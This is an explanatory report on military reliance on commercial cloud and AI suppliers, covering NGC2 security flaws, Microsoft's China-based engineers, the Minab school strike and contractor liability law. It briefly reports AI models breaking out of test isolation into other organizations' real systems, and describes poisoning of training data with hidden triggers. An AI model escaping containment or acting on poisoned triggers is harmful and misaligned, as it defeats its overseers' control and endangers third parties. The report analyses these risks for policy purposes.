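The effect on the Israeli military's purchasing is clearer than the effect on its intelligence work. By May 2026 defense units had reportedly moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* presents the affair as evidence that building defense systems on the clouds of global companies has drawbacks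 for Israel.

Other armed forces that rent computing services from foreign companies face pressures they cannot control. Microsoft employees disrupted company events, and 60 investors holding $80 million of its shares demanded a review of how it monitored customers' misuse of AI. The location of the servers also exposed the company to European law. A military can reduce some of these risks by storing its data in its own country, keeping a second copy elsewhere and negotiating a long notice period before any suspension.

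Israel has so far responded by relying more on two other American companies, Amazon and Google, under stricter contracts. Those contracts may keep the companies from withdrawing their services, but they cannot bind the US government, which could still order either company to stop providing them.

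## Security risks from suppliers: the US Army's battlefield network and Microsoft's cloud support

A supplier can also endanger a military customer through weak security, even when they have no dispute over how the customer uses its products. Two American cases became public in 2025. In one, an Army official found serious security flaws in a battlefield network within about two months of the Army awarding a team of technology companies the contract to build it. In the other, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade, a problem that Pentagon officials missed through three administrations.

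### The Army memo

The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace the separate systems it uses for artillery, logistics and airspace. Soldiers and commanders would draw on one pool of data, with AI tools and other applications running on top. In July 2025 the Army chose a team led by Anduril to build a prototype under a $100 million other transaction agreement. Anduril's partners included Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. According to Anduril, the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks later.

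On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo on the prototype battlefield network. He was responsible for authorizing it to operate. According to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), he wrote that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did, and it hosted other companies' applications that the Army had never assessed for security.

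These faults made each other worse. An intruder who stole one soldier's login could have read everything on the system, and without logs nobody could have worked out later what the intruder took. Each unchecked application was another possible way in. Chiulli told the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access".

One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. The 25 were more worrying than these larger numbers, because code scanners flag many weaknesses that turn out to be harmless.

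Chiulli also suggested a cause, "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process", according to Pomerleau's Breaking Defense article *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Breaking Defense had obtained the memo.

### The replies and the later tests

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may well be true, but Chiulli was writing about the whole system, which includes other companies' applications.

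The best argument for the Army and its suppliers is that the memo came at the prototype stage, which is the right time to find such faults because no unit depends on the system yet. Faults of this kind also predate Silicon Valley's involvement. Fortune (2016) reported that DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, had warned repeatedly about cyber vulnerabilities in an earlier Army network built by General Dynamics, a traditional defense contractor. DOT&E saw a risk to the whole defense network because so many systems were connected to the Army's.

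It is harder to establish that the companies fixed everything Chiulli found. At a field test in December 2025, the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025), but that result measures whether the network worked, not whether it was secure. The Army's testing command evaluated another event in early 2026 and reported progress in every part of the network. But about five months after the memo, it still listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

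The fullest later evidence comes from an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, when the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The Army official in charge of the program said every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before joining. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is an improvement on a system with no logs. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defenses over the past year, but Axios does not report the results. Officials did not tell Axios whether the network now limits users to the data they need.

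Soldiers need security they can use. An earlier version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once and to run the other checks in the background. A single login makes sense in a moving vehicle, but it makes a captured tablet more useful to an enemy if the background checks fail. At Fort Irwin, poor connections temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the network, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets.

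At the end of that exercise, the Army declared the network ready for other units, while the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). A month earlier, the Army had put Anduril, still working with Palantir, in charge of the shared data layer. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by late 2032, so any remaining flaw in that layer could spread across much of the Army.

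Chiulli's memo is an example of government assurance working. An official with the authority to refuse approval reviewed what the companies had delivered and bluntly described its problems. His candor does not seem to have hurt his career, since the U.S. Army later listed him as its acting chief information officer. But the public learned of the memo only through a leak.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

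The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. About a decade ago, Pentagon officials worried about what Microsoft's use of engineers in many countries would mean for its cloud services. ProPublica found that Microsoft responded by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised foreign engineers working on Pentagon systems and were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage.

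Many escorts were former military personnel whom recruiters had chosen for their security clearances, and they often lacked the technical skill to follow what the engineers were doing. A clearance is evidence that someone can keep a secret, but an escort also has to be able to distinguish a routine repair from the installation of a backdoor.

Chinese law gives officials broad power to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security forces. ProPublica reported a serious opening for espionage but did not report a known theft. Microsoft said it "tightly monitored" the escorted sessions and had other layers of protection.

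### How the arrangement passed review

A company that wants to sell cloud services to the Pentagon writes a system security plan describing its protections. An outside assessor checks the plan, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, decides whether to accept it. A similar government-wide program called FedRAMP has operated since 2011.

ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025, which first mentioned escorts about two-thirds of the way through. In the plan, Microsoft disclosed that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access, but not that those people could be foreigners working in China or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the arrangement and that the government approved it.

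Microsoft hired and paid the assessor, Kratos, as the rules allow. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials. Kratos described its job as determining whether "security controls are documented accurately", and would not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened workers could be foreign. A badly designed control can pass such a check if it is described accurately.

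A former Microsoft employee who worked with Kratos told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently" denied this and pointed out that an independent industry group audits it for impartiality. The accusation comes from one anonymous person, and nothing else in the reporting shows that Kratos skewed its findings. Even so, companies have a conflict of interest with their assessors because they pay them. A former official at the agency that houses FedRAMP compared the system to a restaurant paying for its own health inspector.

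DISA had no such conflict, and it still accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". That is too kind to the reviewers, because anyone who read the words "non-screened personnel" could have asked who these people were and where they worked. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, blamed both Microsoft's disclosures and the government's oversight, which seems right. In the Nimrod case, officials also accepted documents that should have prompted questions.

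### What changed

Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China to support Pentagon cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the systems. But his office later told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might still be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending on their country, if they could view the systems but not operate them.

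In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a warning and ordered an audit. In September it banned technology vendors from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

The ban removes the most obvious danger, but it does not give escorts the skills they lacked or change who pays the assessor. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts. It confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement for a cloud serving other parts of the government. The Pentagon treats security plans as proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Microsoft's later plans are clearer.

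### Risks particular to AI suppliers

AI suppliers have all of these problems and some that come from how models are made. A developer's most valuable asset is its model's weights, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. A thief could run the stolen model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If the military used the same model, the thief could also search in private for inputs that mislead it. The military would then have to replace the model and test the replacement, because changing passwords would not help.

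Employees are the people most likely to have access to the weights or to influence training. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Fox that he is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals in American AI laboratories. But screening by nationality would miss an American who took a bribe. Limiting who can copy the weights and logging every attempt would protect against both kinds of insider.

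An outsider can interfere with a model's training without breaking into any system. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can publish pages that pair a chosen phrase with a false answer and hope the developer collects them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned DefenseScoop about such poisoning and about hidden triggers, which ordinary tests seldom find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, asked what would happen if an officer used a model to write an intelligence assessment, but China had tampered with the training data and the model's answer was the opposite of the truth.

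Updates are a risk even when the supplier is honest. If the military holds the weights, it can compute a digital fingerprint of the file to check whether anyone has changed it. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the military's main way to check is to ask the model the same questions regularly and compare the answers. Small changes are hard to spot this way because many models give slightly different answers each time. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI requires government approval for material changes, but enforcing such a rule requires a way to detect changes that the supplier did not report.

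### Public data or purpose-built models

Khlaaf argues that commercial models are a "much more significant safety and security threat" than models built for the military. The argument is strongest for narrow jobs such as recognizing vehicles. A military can collect and label its own images for that job, record where each came from and keep them secret. Attackers then cannot poison the images by putting up a website, or test attacks on a public version of the model. Even the developer of a model trained on billions of web pages may not know everything in its training data.

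A large technology company may still protect its systems better than the military would. Millions of people use commercial models, and many try to break them, so weaknesses tend to surface early. A military model with a few thousand users gets no such scrutiny. The armed forces' own record is also mixed. The faults in the older Army network persisted for a long time, and DISA accepted Microsoft's plan. Companies would also still be involved in building a model for the military, and an insider at a contractor could poison a private data set as easily as a public one.

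Neither side has offered a test in which skilled attackers put equal effort into attacking both kinds of model. Khlaaf probably has the better case on target recognition, because a military can realistically control the data. But a model built only from the military's own documents would probably be much worse at drafting and summarizing text, so the practical choice for those tasks is between a commercial model with tight limits on what it can access and no model at all.

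### Models that got out of their tests

Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to evaluate their models, ran some of the 2026 tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' real systems.

A test of hacking ability has to give the model something to attack, normally a practice network isolated from the internet, but in these cases the isolation failed. The companies were better at writing hard tests than at containing the models being tested. Hiring an outside tester can also make containment harder, because the developer and the tester may each assume that the other has checked the isolation.

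The incidents matter to the Pentagon because it relies on the same companies for evidence about their models. A similar failure on a military network could expose secrets or interrupt an operation. The incidents are a good reason for the government to inspect the test setup as well as the scores, and to run the riskiest tests on ranges it controls. They don't justify stopping the tests, because a buyer needs to know before deploying a model whether it breaks into other people's systems.

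*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures it did not make public. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

### What Congress has proposed

In October 2026 Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, those companies would have to report:

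- their security policies and practices
- who has access to the weights and to training
- any theft, sabotage or unauthorized access
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for

A company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem was "material".

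The rule on access is the bill's most useful part, because it would make companies answer the kind of question that nobody asked Microsoft. Regular certification would also make a vague answer riskier for the executive who signs it. But the companies would still write the reports, and Vincent describes no outside check on them. The deadlines start only when a company discovers a problem, so a company with poor monitoring could comply while knowing very little. The company would presumably also be the first to judge what is material.

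The threshold also leaves a gap, because Chiulli found the unassessed applications on the Army's network among third-party products, and most of the network's 60-odd vendors probably have contracts far below $100 million. Regulators would also have to decide whether to value a contract at its ceiling, since the amount committed can be far smaller, as it was with OpenAI's first Pentagon award.

Congress has also used the annual defense authorization acts to address AI security. GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that the draft included security requirements for AI purchases, aimed at insider and supply chain risks. It also lists an assessment of AI models in defense use and an audit of cloud contracts with foreign exposure. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that the final act strongly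 emphasized protecting AI from adversaries. A version before Congress in December 2025 would have withheld half the development money for the Army's network until the Army reported to lawmakers, according to The Washington Times (2025).

For fiscal 2027, the House has taken a gentler approach than Banks and Gillibrand. Its bill, which passed 219–206 in July, would set up a Pentagon program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An earlier House draft proposed protecting reports from service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. That would cover the small vendors that the Senate bill leaves out, and people report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment. But Wiley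 found it unclear who would have to report and doubted that the protection was as secure as it looked. In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment on insider threats at AI contractors, but its guidance would be voluntary (Jackson, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

None of the fiscal 2027 proposals was law by mid-November 2026. The Senate failed to open debate on its own defense bill in July, and the November elections left the future of the whole act uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected the act and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time".

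## The Minab school strike and the law on suing military contractors

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. By mid-October the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. But officials working on the Pentagon's investigation have told reporters that the strike was an American mistake, and that people had relied too much on the AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

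The strike raises the question of who is responsible for the harm when a company's software helps choose a target. American law gives the victims' families very little recourse.

### The death toll

Early death tolls vary. In the first days, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quoted an Iranian ambassador's claim that 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. On March 11, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

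Later counts are lower and similar to one another. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day. Gulf News reports that 22 of them occurred in the other strike, on a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.

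In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in March that every figure came from the Iranian regime, which was a fair caution at the time. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, which answers her other question of why 65 boys would have been in a girls' school.

### How the school stayed on the target list

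*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the strike's cause. It relies on anonymous officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The inquiry's report is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the officials' account against the evidence.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. US intelligence had classified the site as a military facility, and nobody corrected the entry after the site's use changed. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and the two had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

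In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and planners had little time to finish their target lists. They entered the site into Maven under the site's old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work on these lists from hours to minutes. People still had to review each target, in a sequence that traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

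No one from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the school. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, and the team at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Their review had been routine in recent years but was not mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have stopped the strike, but it would have had a good chance, because the teams' job included mapping nearby civilians and a painted playground was visible from space.

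The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls finished by 2017, so either the images were older than reported or someone missed what was in them. Newer images would have solved only the first problem.

The UN mission describes the intelligence differently. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified information suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true if planners combined a new tip with an old database entry, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would settle the matter.

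### The part played by AI

According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that information about the target was out of date. If so, people ignored the kind of warning that others expected the software to give.

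Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person said it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

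The public evidence supports the conclusion that Maven carried a wrong classification from government records into a list of recommended targets, and that some people trusted the result too much. No published evidence shows that a computer-vision model mistook the school for a barracks or that a language model proposed hitting it.

Evidence about the wider campaign cannot fill that gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the platform US forces used for the opening strikes ran Anthropic's Claude. Claude may therefore have handled information about Minab, but this does not show that it did. Dario Amodei has said he does not know what role Claude played. In March, Centcom declined to say whether AI had any role in the strike.

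Amodei also argued that the strike could not have violated his company's limits because "a human made that final call, not Claude," according to Amnesty International USA. This is a reasonable reading of a limit on weapons that kill without a human decision. But an officer could satisfy that limit by approving a target list after a few minutes, on the basis of a wrong database entry.

### An investigation without a published report

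Hegseth announced a formal command investigation in March, led by a general from outside Centcom. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. In July, President Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

By then the investigators had nearly finished, if the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right. But in October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

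A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. This deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report.

On September 17, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. In its view, the United States was reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective, because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The findings are not binding, but prosecutors could use them later.

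The White House and the State Department dismissed the report and attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission. American officials have also said repeatedly that the United States never targets civilians. That does not answer the mission's charge of recklessness, because a force that sincerely intends to hit a barracks can still take too little care to check that the building is one.

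### Suing the United States

Nobody can sue the US government for damages without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees, with exceptions. One exception bars claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. Another bars claims arising in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court held in Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain (2004) that this includes injuries abroad caused by mistakes made in the United States. The families from Minab would therefore not avoid this exception by showing that mistakes were made at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa.

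Iranian families have sued American military contractors before. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's computerized air defense system, Aegis. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It held that the combatant-activities exception applied even without a declaration of war. It also reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom the military directs force, even if the military has mistaken who they are, and it applied the same reasoning to the companies.

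Courts also avoid reviewing the choice of targets. American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, and its owners sued, denying that it had any link to terrorism or chemical weapons. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in 2010 because it considered the decision to strike a political question, which judges should leave to the president and Congress.

Service members face a different barrier. In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court decided three cases together, one about a soldier who died in a barracks fire and two about Army surgery. It held that the government is not liable to service members for injuries "incident to service". They and their families receive benefits without having to prove fault, but cannot sue the government for more. The rule protects only the government, so injured soldiers have often sued the companies that made their equipment.

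### The contractor's defense

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 when his aircraft crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father argued that Boyle had survived the impact but could not get out because the escape hatch opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000 against United Technologies, whose Sikorsky division had built the helicopter.

In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal interests can override state law in such a case, and sent it back to the appeals court. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

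1. The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Scalia started from the government's own immunity. Congress had protected officials from lawsuits over policy choices, and designing a weapon involves many such choices, since extra safety may reduce speed, range or firepower. A jury that punished the manufacturer for the design would indirectly be punishing the official's choice. Scalia added the duty to warn because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to protect its contract.

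He also said the defense would fail if, for example, an official ordered stock helicopters by model number and they happened to have hatches that open outward. The government would not really have chosen that feature, so a court would have no official judgment to protect.

Lower courts later gave contractors broader protection in war zones by borrowing the combatant-activities exception, as the court had done for the makers of Aegis. The Supreme Court limited that protection in Hencely v. Fluor in April 2026. In 2016, a suicide bomber attacked Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and severely injured Winston Hencely, an Army specialist. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a company that supplied services to the Army, and had built his bomb on the job. Army investigators put much of the blame on Fluor's failure to supervise him. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law,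 and a federal appeals court held that wartime federal interests blocked his claims.

The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to revive the suit. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that federal law did not displace Hencely's claims when the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct he complained of. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government, and that states may not regulate security on a base in a war zone. The ruling let Hencely try to prove his case but did not find Fluor liable.

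In Al Shimari v. CACI, a case that began in 2008, three Iraqis formerly held by the US military at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators there, over deliberate abuse. They used the Alien Tort Statute, an 18th-century law that lets foreigners sue over violations of well-established international rules. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring with soldiers to mistreat the plaintiffs and awarded them $42 million. CACI, which denies wrongdoing, appealed. The verdict shows that foreign victims can get a contractor before an American jury, but these three needed 16 years and an accusation of torture or similar cruelty, which is not comparable to a software company carelessly mislabeling a building.

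### Specifying what a model has learned

An official can approve an engineer's drawing of an escape hatch, but a trained model has no such drawing to approve. The Pentagon could specify how accurate the model must be, the conditions in which it must work and the data a company may train it on, but not how it will label each building it encounters.

A contract might require a vision model to classify at least 95 percent of buildings correctly in a set of test images. If the model passes but later labels a clinic as an ammunition store, the supplier can argue that the government approved an error rate of up to 5 percent and that the model met the requirement. The victims' lawyers can reply that nobody in the government considered this kind of error, let alone accepted it in exchange for some military benefit. The lawyers would have the stronger argument if the contract set only an overall score,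 because the supplier would then be free to decide which mistakes the model made.

In Trevino v. General Dynamics (1989), a case about five Navy divers who died in a submarine diving chamber, an appeals court held that officials' signatures on the plans were not enough to protect the company from liability if they had merely rubber-stamped its choices. However, in Dowd v. Textron (1986), another court had ruled for the supplier of a helicopter rotor because the Army knew the rotor's dangers from long experience and kept using it.

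Both decisions would make testing important in a case about AI. A supplier would have a strong defense if government testers had found that its model confused clinics with ammunition stores in 8 percent of images, and an official had accepted that risk in writing. The defense would be much weaker if the program office had copied the company's test summary into its own file. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to want demanding government testers, though it is unclear whether they see it that way.

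The defense fits frontier models badly because the developer makes nearly all the design choices before the Pentagon buys access, much as when the military orders a stock helicopter by its model number. A lawful-use clause doesn't help the developer, because it specifies what the military may do with a model, not how the model must behave. The defense may fit better when the Pentagon asks for changes to a model. If a contract did require "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI denies having accepted, a supplier could argue that the government had specified how readily the model should answer.

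Even if the specifications were precise enough, the supplier would have to show that its model met them. One wrong label does not prove that a model fell short of 95 percent accuracy, so the parties would need a large sample of its results in similar conditions, from the version the military was using that day. The military would hold most of that evidence, and much of it would be secret. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss cases that cannot proceed without that evidence.

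### What the supplier must disclose

Boyle's third condition concerns what the supplier actually knew. A company whose own tests show that its model often mislabels schools near military bases must tell the government or lose the defense. A warning in the manual that AI can make mistakes should not be enough, because the government already knows that and cannot act on it. A useful warning would describe the kind of building mislabeled, the conditions and the error rate.

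The duty to warn is hard to apply here because developers know about their models' faults in very different ways. One engineer may have seen three odd results and dismissed them, while another team may have a spreadsheet of thousands of unsorted errors. Companies also keep discovering faults after delivery. Boyle involved a helicopter whose design was long settled, so Scalia had no reason to explain how the duty would apply to a product that changes every month.

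A duty to disclose only known dangers also gives careless companies an advantage, since a company that runs few tests has little to disclose. The Pentagon can fix this by writing contracts that require specified tests and send the raw results to its own testers. A company that didn't run the tests would then be in breach of contract.

The Nimrod example shows how hard it could be to establish what the government knew. BAE Systems' silence about its unfinished work looks like a clear failure to warn, but a company in its position would argue that the government knew whatever was in the reports it had received. A court would then have to decide whether a buyer counts as knowing something in a report its staff did not read.

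### A wrong target and the routes to a remedy

Suppose a company's vision model labels an apartment building in a foreign city as an enemy command post. The targeting software lists the building as a target, and an officer with four minutes to decide approves the strike. The strike kills thirty residents, and falling debris kills two American soldiers patrolling nearby. The original mistake here is in the supplier's product, whereas at Minab the wrong label came from the government's own records.

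The residents' families cannot recover damages from the United States in court, because the strike was a combatant activity in a foreign country. The Pentagon can offer condolence payments, but these are not compensation for a legal wrong, and families have no right to demand them. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the Pentagon paid about $6,000 for each death.

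The families could also sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. The company would raise the Boyle defense, and would cite the Aegis case to argue that nobody owed the residents a duty of care. It would also argue that the officer's decision, not its software, caused the deaths. Hencely helps the families somewhat, because the government did not order or authorize the company to supply a model that mislabels homes. But the contractor in Hencely was accused of failing to supervise its worker, whereas here the military itself fired the missile, and Thomas's reasoning may not cover that situation. The case would most likely be dismissed before trial. The families' best chance would come from an insider with documents showing that the company knew about the fault and hid it.

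The soldiers' families can't sue the government either, because of Feres. But their claim against the company is probably stronger than the residents', because the military directed no force at the patrol, so the reasoning in the Aegis case does not fit well. The same faulty label could lead to a trial over the two soldiers' deaths but not over the thirty residents' deaths.

Under the contract, the Pentagon can demand a corrected model, withhold payment or end the deal. Recovering the cost of the strike's consequences would be harder. Under the government's standard terms for commercial products, a supplier is not liable for consequential damages from defects in goods the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. If the company lied about its test results, the government could sue under the False Claims Act and collect up to three times its losses. That money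 would go to the Treasury and any whistleblower who brought the case, not to the families.

If the company loses, the Pentagon may cover the judgment. Under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, it can agree to indemnify a contractor (cover its losses) for risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Nobody has settled whether software that recommends targets qualifies. An indemnity would help the victims by ensuring there was money to pay a judgment, but it would also remove much of the company's incentive to avoid one.

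Military discipline would fall on the officer and perhaps on the officer's superiors. Commanders can reprimand, demote or court-martial someone for dereliction of duty. They would have to decide whether it was negligent to trust a tool that the Pentagon had approved and told everyone to use, and the officer would have a good defense. The military disciplined 16 people after Kunduz, without bringing criminal charges, and punished nobody after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed 10 civilians. The engineers who trained the model would normally be outside the military's disciplinary system.

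Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so the United States would be responsible for the strike whoever wrote the software. If the attack was unlawful, for example because officers had not done what was feasible to verify the target, the United States would owe reparation. That obligation is between states, so the victims' government would usually have to claim it. The International Court of Justice can hear such a case only if both states have consented. Iran based some earlier cases on a treaty of amity with the United States, but that treaty ended in 2019. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, not companies.

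In 1996, eight years after the shootdown of Flight 655 and after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The lawsuits against the government and the makers of Aegis had won no compensation. In a similar case today, the families' compensation would depend on their government's bargaining position and on relations between the two countries.

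Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to examine, before any strike, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. The Pentagon could class software that only recommends targets as a planning tool, which may exempt it from review. Reviewing such software would be better, because lawyers could then ask for its error rates on homes, schools and hospitals before anyone used it. However, a review ends in an internal legal opinion, which the families could not enforce.

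### The argument over shielding contractors

Scalia's main economic argument was that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. Taxpayers would then pay for claims that Congress had protected the Treasury from. Some companies might also refuse military work, probably starting with small firms that cannot afford insurance.

Control also matters, because a supplier of targeting software doesn't choose the war, write the rules of engagement or decide how much time an officer has. Palantir can fairly say that it did not create the entry that described a school as a military site. If a jury could hold a supplier liable for everything that followed from such an entry, sensible suppliers would fill their products with warnings and restrictions that commanders had not asked for. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to this kind of interference.

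Justice William Brennan, who dissented in Boyle, thought creating the defense was not the Court's role. Congress had considered bills to protect contractors but had not passed them. He was also troubled that the families of dead service members would go without compensation, since Feres already barred them from suing the government.

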